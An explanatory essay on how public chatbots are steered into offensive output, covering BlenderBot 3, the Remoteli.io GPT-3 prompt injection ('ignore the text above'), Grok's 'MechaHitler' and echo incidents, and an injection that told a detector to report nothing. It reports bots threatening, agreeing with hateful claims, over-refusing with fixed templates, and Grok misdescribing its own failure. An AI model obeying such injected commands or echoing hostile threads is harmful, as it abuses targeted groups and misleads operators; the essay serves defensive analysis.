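After BlenderBot 3 had been online for several months, Meta's researchers found that the bot's own messages were a better source of training examples than its users' messages. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 of its conversations and estimated that about 30% of participants were hostile or sent toxic messages. Paid raters judged 66.3% of the users' messages to be good, compared with 83.1% of the bot's. In hostile conversations, they considered 23% of the users' messages inappropriate, but only 2.4% of the bot's.

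Hostile conversations were much rarer in a small trial before the launch, and became common only after the bot attracted attention from the press and on social media. Microsoft had a similar experience with its user studies for Tay. An operator who estimates the number of trolls from such a trial will probably make the defences too weak.

Xu and colleagues trained a version of the bot with 3 billion weights on everything users had written, and the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated as good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. They then trained it on the bot's own replies, which Weeks and colleagues had excluded to avoid reinforcing mistakes. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues used a classifier trained on human ratings to sort the replies into good and bad, and trained the bot to make the bad ones less likely. The share of good replies rose to 90.4%.

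With this method, the bot no longer learns to imitate its users, so an attacker can't plant a sentence just by typing it. He can still provoke a bad reply and then rate it as good. Xu and colleagues therefore removed ratings from users who disagreed too often with a classifier trained on other ratings. This raised the rating classifier's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training it instead on 22,928 judgements from paid raters raised its accuracy to 88.8%.

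For the full-sized successor, BlenderBot 3x, the researchers also discarded replies the classifier had rated as good if the bot had given them to users who wrote unsafe messages. Paid raters judged 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%, and the share judged inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. However, this comparison used only conversations that were harmless up to the rated reply, so it is weak evidence of how the bot responds to provocation.

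Tests of the smaller version suggest that training the bot on ratings alone is not enough to keep its replies safe. In the most hostile conversations, 64.2% of the original bot's replies were safe, and training on ratings lowered this to 59.8%. Adding examples of polite refusals raised the share of safe replies to more than 99%. With one fixed refusal, though, the bot refused so often that only 39.7% of its replies counted as good. Varying the refusals and training the bot not to use them in harmless conversations brought the share of good replies back to 90.4%.

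The varied refusals come from templates such as "Talking about ___ in this context seems to be a sensitive subject", and the program fills the blank with a name or topic from the user's last message. If a user had invented an insulting name for somebody, a bot trained on such examples could repeat it while declining to discuss it. A fixed refusal would avoid this, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether it would work as well as varied ones once the bot had learned when not to use it.

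## Language-model bots that answer in public threads

An attacker who poisons a bot's training data has to wait for the next round of training. But when a language model answers in a public thread, anyone with an account on the platform can influence its next post, because the program includes the thread in the model's input.

### Words made from pieces

Many neural chatbots of the mid-2010s chose each word from a fixed list of perhaps 50,000. If a user mentioned a surname that was not on the list, the network could only write a marker meaning "unknown word". To solve this, researchers developed copy mechanisms, which let a network take a word directly from the user's message. A common form combines the two sources like this:

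P(word) = g × P_list(word) + (1 − g) × P_copy(word)

P_list is the word's probability on the fixed list. P_copy is the share of the network's attention that falls on that word in the user's message. The network calculates g, a number between 0 and 1, for each word it writes. Suppose a user writes "My cousin Xanthe hates the rain" and "Xanthe" is not on the list, so its P_list is zero. If g is 0.4 and 70% of the attention falls on "Xanthe", the probability that the network writes the name is (1 − 0.4) × 0.7 = 42%. If an operator fixed g at 1, the network would stop copying and could again write only the words on its list.

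GPT-3 and later language models offer no such switch. They generate text from subword tokens, which usually include single characters as well as words and word fragments, so they can produce any string. They also learn in training that an unusual word is likely to recur once it has appeared in a text.

Suppose somebody coins the insult "snorgle", which a model splits into "sn", "org" and "le". Without prompting, the three tokens might have probabilities of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so the model would write the word once in 100 million attempts. If a user's post contains the word and asks the bot to say it, each probability might rise to 95%, and the chance of the whole word to 86%. These figures are invented, but they show why the operator can't rely on the word's rarity to keep the bot from writing it. A blocklist doesn't help either, because the word is too new to be on it.

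### A jobs bot that took orders from strangers

Remoteli.io, a website that collects remote job offers, had a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), a few Twitter users found on 15 September 2022 that they could make the bot say whatever they wanted. They told it to ignore the text above and respond with something else. Gizmodo stressed how little technical skill this took.

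The bot's program joined an instruction from the operator to the user's tweet. GPT-3 continued the two as a single text and often followed whichever command came last. Users also got the bot to publish the instruction, which The Decoder showed was to respond "with a positive attitude towards remote work in the 'we' form".

Some users dictated nonsense to the bot, and others got it to claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The programmer Simon Willison's favourite was a tweet that asked for a credible threat against the president. He records the bot's reply as "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work".

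Unlike with Tay's echoes, the user chose only the subject of this reply. GPT-3 composed the threat, still using "we" and promoting remote work as the operator had asked. A filter for text copied from the tweet would have found little more than "the president", and a list of slurs would have matched nothing. The Decoder thought some of the bot's posts broke Twitter's rules badly enough to justify a ban.

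The bot answered every tweet that mentioned remote work, whether or not the writer wanted an answer, which X's present automation rules would forbid.

Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, compared the attack with SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types a database command into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text. Willison had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". A programmer quoted by Gizmodo doubted that a similar fix existed, because language models have no formal syntax that would make a stranger's command an error.

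### Grok and the tone of the thread

Grok is a chatbot by xAI, the company that owns X. It first appeared in November 2023, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Czopek, 2025). X users tag it in a thread and ask something like "is this accurate?", and it often answers in a post of fewer than 450 characters (Czopek, 2025). The person who tags Grok may not have written the post they are asking about, and may disagree with all of it.

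On Tuesday 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into "recommending a second Holocaust", while other users prompted it to write violent rape narratives. By the afternoon it was producing only images, and later it stopped producing those too.

xAI traced the posts to an update of about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which, by the account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), brought obsolete instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, or until about three the next afternoon. xAI said that it made Grok refer directly to "existing X user posts", even extremist ones, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported. People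 could still talk to Grok privately while its public account was frozen.

Willison (2025) reproduces the part of the statement that names the instructions. xAI's staff looked for them by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the fault disappears, and settled on three:

- One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct.
- One read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
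- One told it to reply like a human, keep the conversation engaging, and not repeat information that was already in the post.

As a result, xAI said, Grok gave priority to "adhering to prior posts in the thread, including any unsavory posts", instead of answering responsibly or refusing. If this is right, an attacker could fill a thread with hateful posts and let someone else tag the bot. Grok's own replies also become part of the thread, so one bad answer makes the next more likely.

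The ban on repetition did not prevent this, and may have made the posts harder to filter. A model that reflects the tone of a hateful post without repeating its content has to express the same hostility in new words, so a program that compares the reply with the thread would find little copied text.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave a shorter explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Both accounts put part of the blame on users, as Microsoft's first statement about Tay did. But xAI itself had instructed Grok to reflect the tone of other people's posts, and Grok did so.

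xAI's explanation also can't cover everything. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, an opinion column, quotes an exchange from the weekend before, at least a day earlier than the update that xAI blamed. A user asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films. Grok answered yes, named Jewish executives, and linked their numbers to "progressive ideologies". That same weekend, as Czopek reported, xAI had changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". NBC News found that Grok had previously criticised such claims about Hollywood as antisemitic myths.

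The published instructions are therefore the more likely cause of the weekend replies, while the obsolete ones may have made matters worse on Monday night. Nobody outside xAI can separate the two effects, because the excerpts of its statement contain no figures from the ablations, and Grok can answer the same question differently each time. Users did not cause every Grok scandal. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification", according to CBS News.

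Twitter could have suspended Remoteli.io's account, but Grok's operator owned the platform, so suspension was not a threat and governments stepped in. NPR reported that Poland planned to complain to the European Commission. A Turkish court ordered a ban after Grok insulted President Erdoğan and his late mother, according to Value The Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. These insults also show that a filter for a bot on a worldwide platform has to cover more languages than English.

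### Agreeing without a slur

Grok's answer about Hollywood is an example of the yea-sayer effect. The user expressed the view in a leading question without naming the group, and the bot agreed and named the group. Neither post contained a word that a filter could sensibly ban.

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happened with an earlier generation of bots. They collected 2,000 threads from the discussion site Reddit, choosing half at random and half because a classifier had judged the last comment offensive. GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a smaller model trained on 147 million Reddit threads, each continued every thread. Five paid workers then marked whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with the earlier ones.

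Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of harmless ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that users who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it, so those who reply tend to agree with it. The threads used to train a model don't record this silent disapproval. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one.

DialoGPT's makers had removed threads with offensive phrases before training. It did produce fewer offensive replies than GPT-3, 179 against 389, but it also produced a kind that is harder to find. Baheti and colleagues searched the offensive replies for 378 bad words, phrases and patterns:

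| Author of the replies | Offensive replies containing a listed term | Found by the list | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 3.35% | 6 | 173 |
| GPT-3 | 39.59% | 154 | 235 |

Cleaning the training data taught DialoGPT to avoid listed offensive words, but much of the hostility remained. Two thirds of the offensive replies by human Reddit users contained a listed word, so a moderator who tests a word list on people's comments will overestimate how well it catches a bot's offensive replies.

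Agreement is also hard for a program to recognise. The best classifier in the study had an F1 score of 0.385 for agreement. If its precision and recall were equal, it would find fewer than four in ten agreeing replies, and more than six in ten of the replies it flagged would be false alarms. The workers also often disagreed about whether a bot's reply agreed with an earlier comment. They scored 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the replies made little sense, which probably added to the disagreement.

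Baheti and colleagues also tried to train the tendency out of DialoGPT. Their best version agreed with offensive comments 19% less often and gave 29% fewer offensive replies. Companies have since put far more effort into training chat models to reject hateful statements, so neither the old rates nor these improvements are a good guide to how a current model behaves. However, the Grok episode suggests that a few lines of instructions can undo some of that training.

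### Vulgar on request

In March 2026, X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments about a subject of their choice. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) described replies that disparaged Islam and Hinduism with profanities and racist abuse. Other replies were about football clubs. Sky Sports found that Grok had blamed Liverpool's supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, which killed 97 people, although inquests found in 2016 that the victims were unlawfully killed. Manchester United complained to X about Grok's comments on the 1958 Munich air crash.

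Here the users supplied a target and a style, and the model generated the insults from what it had learned in training. The requests were polite enough to pass any filter on users' messages. X's automation rules allow a bot to use profanity with someone who has asked for it, but that person's consent doesn't cover religious groups or bereaved families. X's rules against hateful conduct also make no exception for posts that users request.

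Reuters' *X investigating “racist and offensive” posts generated by Grok AI chatbot* (2026) repeated a Sky News report that X was investigating, but Reuters could not verify the video in which Sky's reporter said so. A day later, X had removed some of the football posts after the clubs complained, but others were still visible, according to Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned*.

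### Word for word again

In August 2026, ten years after Tay, users exploited Grok with a method very close to "repeat after me". They wrote inflammatory statements about Musk into their profiles and asked Grok to repeat the text word for word. Grok did so in public replies, which included a baseless accusation of a sexual crime and a call for Musk's assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reported that X quickly deleted the posts and banned some of the accounts, but screenshots continued to circulate.

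The phrase "prompt-injection glitch" came from Grok, after users asked it what had happened. xAI had issued no statement, and a chatbot's account of its own mistakes is just more generated text. The label also fits poorly because, as far as the published examples show, these profiles contained statements but no commands. The command was in the user's post, the normal place for a request to Grok, so this was verbatim echo.

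Even if xAI had taught Grok to ignore every instruction in a profile, Grok would still have repeated the statements. A rule against quoting profiles would have stopped this version of the trick, but users could have put the same text into an earlier post or a picture. The operator needs to check the finished reply, wherever the words came from.

### Bans on tokens and bans in the prompt

The word ban that Gehman and colleagues tried on GPT-2 blocks a listed sequence of tokens, but a model can often write the same word with different tokens. If "lettuce" is once more the worst insult in English, it has six gaps between its seven letters. Each gap may or may not separate two tokens, which makes

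2⁶ = 64

possible ways of splitting it. Many of them need fragments that aren't in the model's vocabulary, but spelling the word letter by letter will nearly always be possible, and a user can ask for that. An operator would have to ban every available split, as well as versions with capital letters. Searching the finished reply for the word is simpler, because by then it no longer matters which tokens the model used.

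Operators can also list forbidden words in the instructions, which is free and works with any model. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes such a list for Lita, a companion chatbot that the researchers ran for about a month for nine colleagues. Lita kept lapsing into poetic language, and a one-line instruction not to do so wasn't enough, so the researchers banned nine expressions and added examples. The ban applied to Lita's messages but not to the notes it wrote about itself. Afterwards the researchers also counted words for sounds and other sensations, which belong to the same style but were not on the list.

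| Text | Share with a forbidden expression | Share with sensory words | Sensory words per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita's replies | 1.1% | 15.6% | 5.35 |
| Messages that Lita sent unprompted | 0.9% | 21.7% | 5.46 |
| Lita's notes (no ban) | 17.4% | 47.3% | 10.62 |
| Participants' messages | 0% | 4.3% | 2.50 |

The forbidden expressions nearly disappeared where the ban applied. Sensory words remained about twice as common as in the participants' messages, even after adjusting for Lita's messages being longer. The ban also covered the ellipsis (three dots), which still appeared in 13% of replies.

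The comparison with the notes probably makes the ban look more effective than it was, because people and programs write differently in a diary than in a chat. A result about poetry also may not apply to racism. But if slurs followed the same pattern, a model told to avoid a list of them would mostly comply and go on insulting the same people in other words, much as DialoGPT did. Mostly complying is not enough for a busy public account. At a rate of 1%, a bot that posted 100,000 replies a day would use a forbidden word in 1,000 of them, even if its users, like Lita's nine, were not trying to make it break the rule.

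Remoteli.io's bot published its instructions when users asked for them. If the instructions had included a list of slurs, the bot might have posted it too. An operator can avoid this risk by keeping the list out of the model's input and using a separate program to check replies against it.

### Checking the reply

After the July 2025 posts, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", but it didn't explain how. Many of the vulgar posts of March 2026 contained open profanity that even a word list could have caught, which suggests that the check was weak or no longer in force.

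A classifier that processes whole sentences can detect a threat like the one from Remoteli.io's bot, but it also needs the thread to detect agreement. Baheti and colleagues compared a classifier that processed the whole thread with one that processed each comment separately. For replies, the first had an F1 score of 0.67 and the second 0.61. Context may not be the reason for this difference, because the first also did better on the opening comment of a thread (0.74 against 0.60), which has no earlier comments to provide context. The first classifier was built on DialoGPT, so its advantage may come from DialoGPT's training on Reddit conversations.

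Some operators use a second language model as the classifier, but attackers can write instructions to it in their posts. Willison gives an example from 2022 in which a user told a translation program to ignore its task, then added a sentence asking any "injection detector" to report that nothing had happened. The detector reported no injection. Current models are harder to fool with such a simple request, but a detector is still safer if the operator shows it only what it needs. It can check a reply for threats without seeing the thread. Checking whether the reply agrees with the attacker's posts requires reading them, so the detector can't be protected this way.

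The bot could also stay silent when a thread contains hateful posts. Baheti and colleagues mention that chatbots of the time did something similar, but object that toxicity classifiers produce many false alarms. Public threads add a problem that private chats don't have. If a bot like Grok refused to answer wherever it found a slur, anyone who disliked being fact-checked could silence it by adding one to the thread.

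Training a model to be less toxic can also make it avoid certain subjects. Researchers at the University of California San Diego prompted a model to write toxic text, then trained another version to avoid such text. This reduced toxicity by up to 23%, according to UC San Diego's *Cleaning up Online Bots' Act-- and Speech* (2022), but the model then tended to avoid discussing under-represented groups, because its training had linked them with abuse. If Grok had this fault, it might decline to tell a user when a synagogue opens.

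### Separating instructions from posts

Developers today usually pass the operator's instructions and the user's text to a model as separate messages, and companies train their models to give the operator's priority. Remoteli.io's program lacked this separation, which would probably have stopped most of the attacks on it. The separation is still a weaker defence than the fix for SQL injection, because a database cannot run text that arrives as data, while a language model has only learned to treat such text differently and sometimes fails to. IBTimes UK wrote that researchers were still finding such weaknesses in competing systems in August 2026.

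The separation also does not prevent harmful replies that the operator's instructions permit. The judgements in this table are inferences from the published replies, since nobody has tested these defences on the original bots.

| Reply | List of slurs | Separating instructions from posts | Classifier that reads the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remoteli.io's threat against the president | Would miss it | Would probably prevent it | Would probably catch it |
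| Grok's answer about Hollywood | Would miss it | No effect, as the user only asked a question | Might miss it without the question |
| Grok's vulgar comments | Would catch some | No effect, as the request was open | Would probably catch most |
| Grok's copies of profiles | Would miss the threat and the accusation | No effect, for the same reason | Would probably catch the threat, but can't tell whether an accusation is true |

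Giving the operator's instructions strict priority over users' posts could have made Grok's behaviour worse in July 2025, because xAI's instructions told it to reflect the tone of those posts. The simplest fix was to delete that sentence, which a tester could have found beforehand by trying Grok in a few hateful threads. xAI removed the obsolete code and published Grok's new instructions on GitHub, where outsiders can look for similar mistakes. But xAI had already made Grok's instructions public before the July error, and they would not have revealed it if the program was adding old instructions that were missing from the published version.

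### When users write the instructions

Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, is designed to let one user's words reach others. Any user can create a character by filling in a form, and the service gives the text to a language model as a description of how to behave. The creator must also write a greeting, which usually opens the conversation with whoever chooses the character. Other users therefore read the creator's words directly in the greeting, and the description influences the replies they get from the model.

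Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the texts of 5.76 million characters by nearly 338,000 creators for *Caught in a Mafia Romance*. They confirmed that Character.AI checks what creators enter against a list of keywords such as slurs and profanity, but they also found a character described as a "pedophile", which was still there several months after they reported it.

They conclude that the service enforces its filter inconsistently. But the word may never have been on the list, since it is neither a slur nor a swear word and may appear in a serious story. One character is too little evidence to decide between these explanations, or to estimate how many others got through. The failure to act on the report is harder to excuse, because by then a person could have read the description and judged it.

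Kieserman and colleagues studied the descriptions creators wrote but not the characters' replies, so the study doesn't show how often such descriptions lead to offensive replies. A keyword filter on descriptions would be unlikely to prevent those replies, because a creator can use ordinary words to describe a character as contemptuous of a religious group and leave the model to produce the insults. Grok's users likewise asked for vulgarity in ordinary words and left the model to produce the insults.

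Character.AI makes new characters public by default. If they started out private, strangers would not encounter an abusive character until its creator asked to publish it, and the service could test its replies before approving it.
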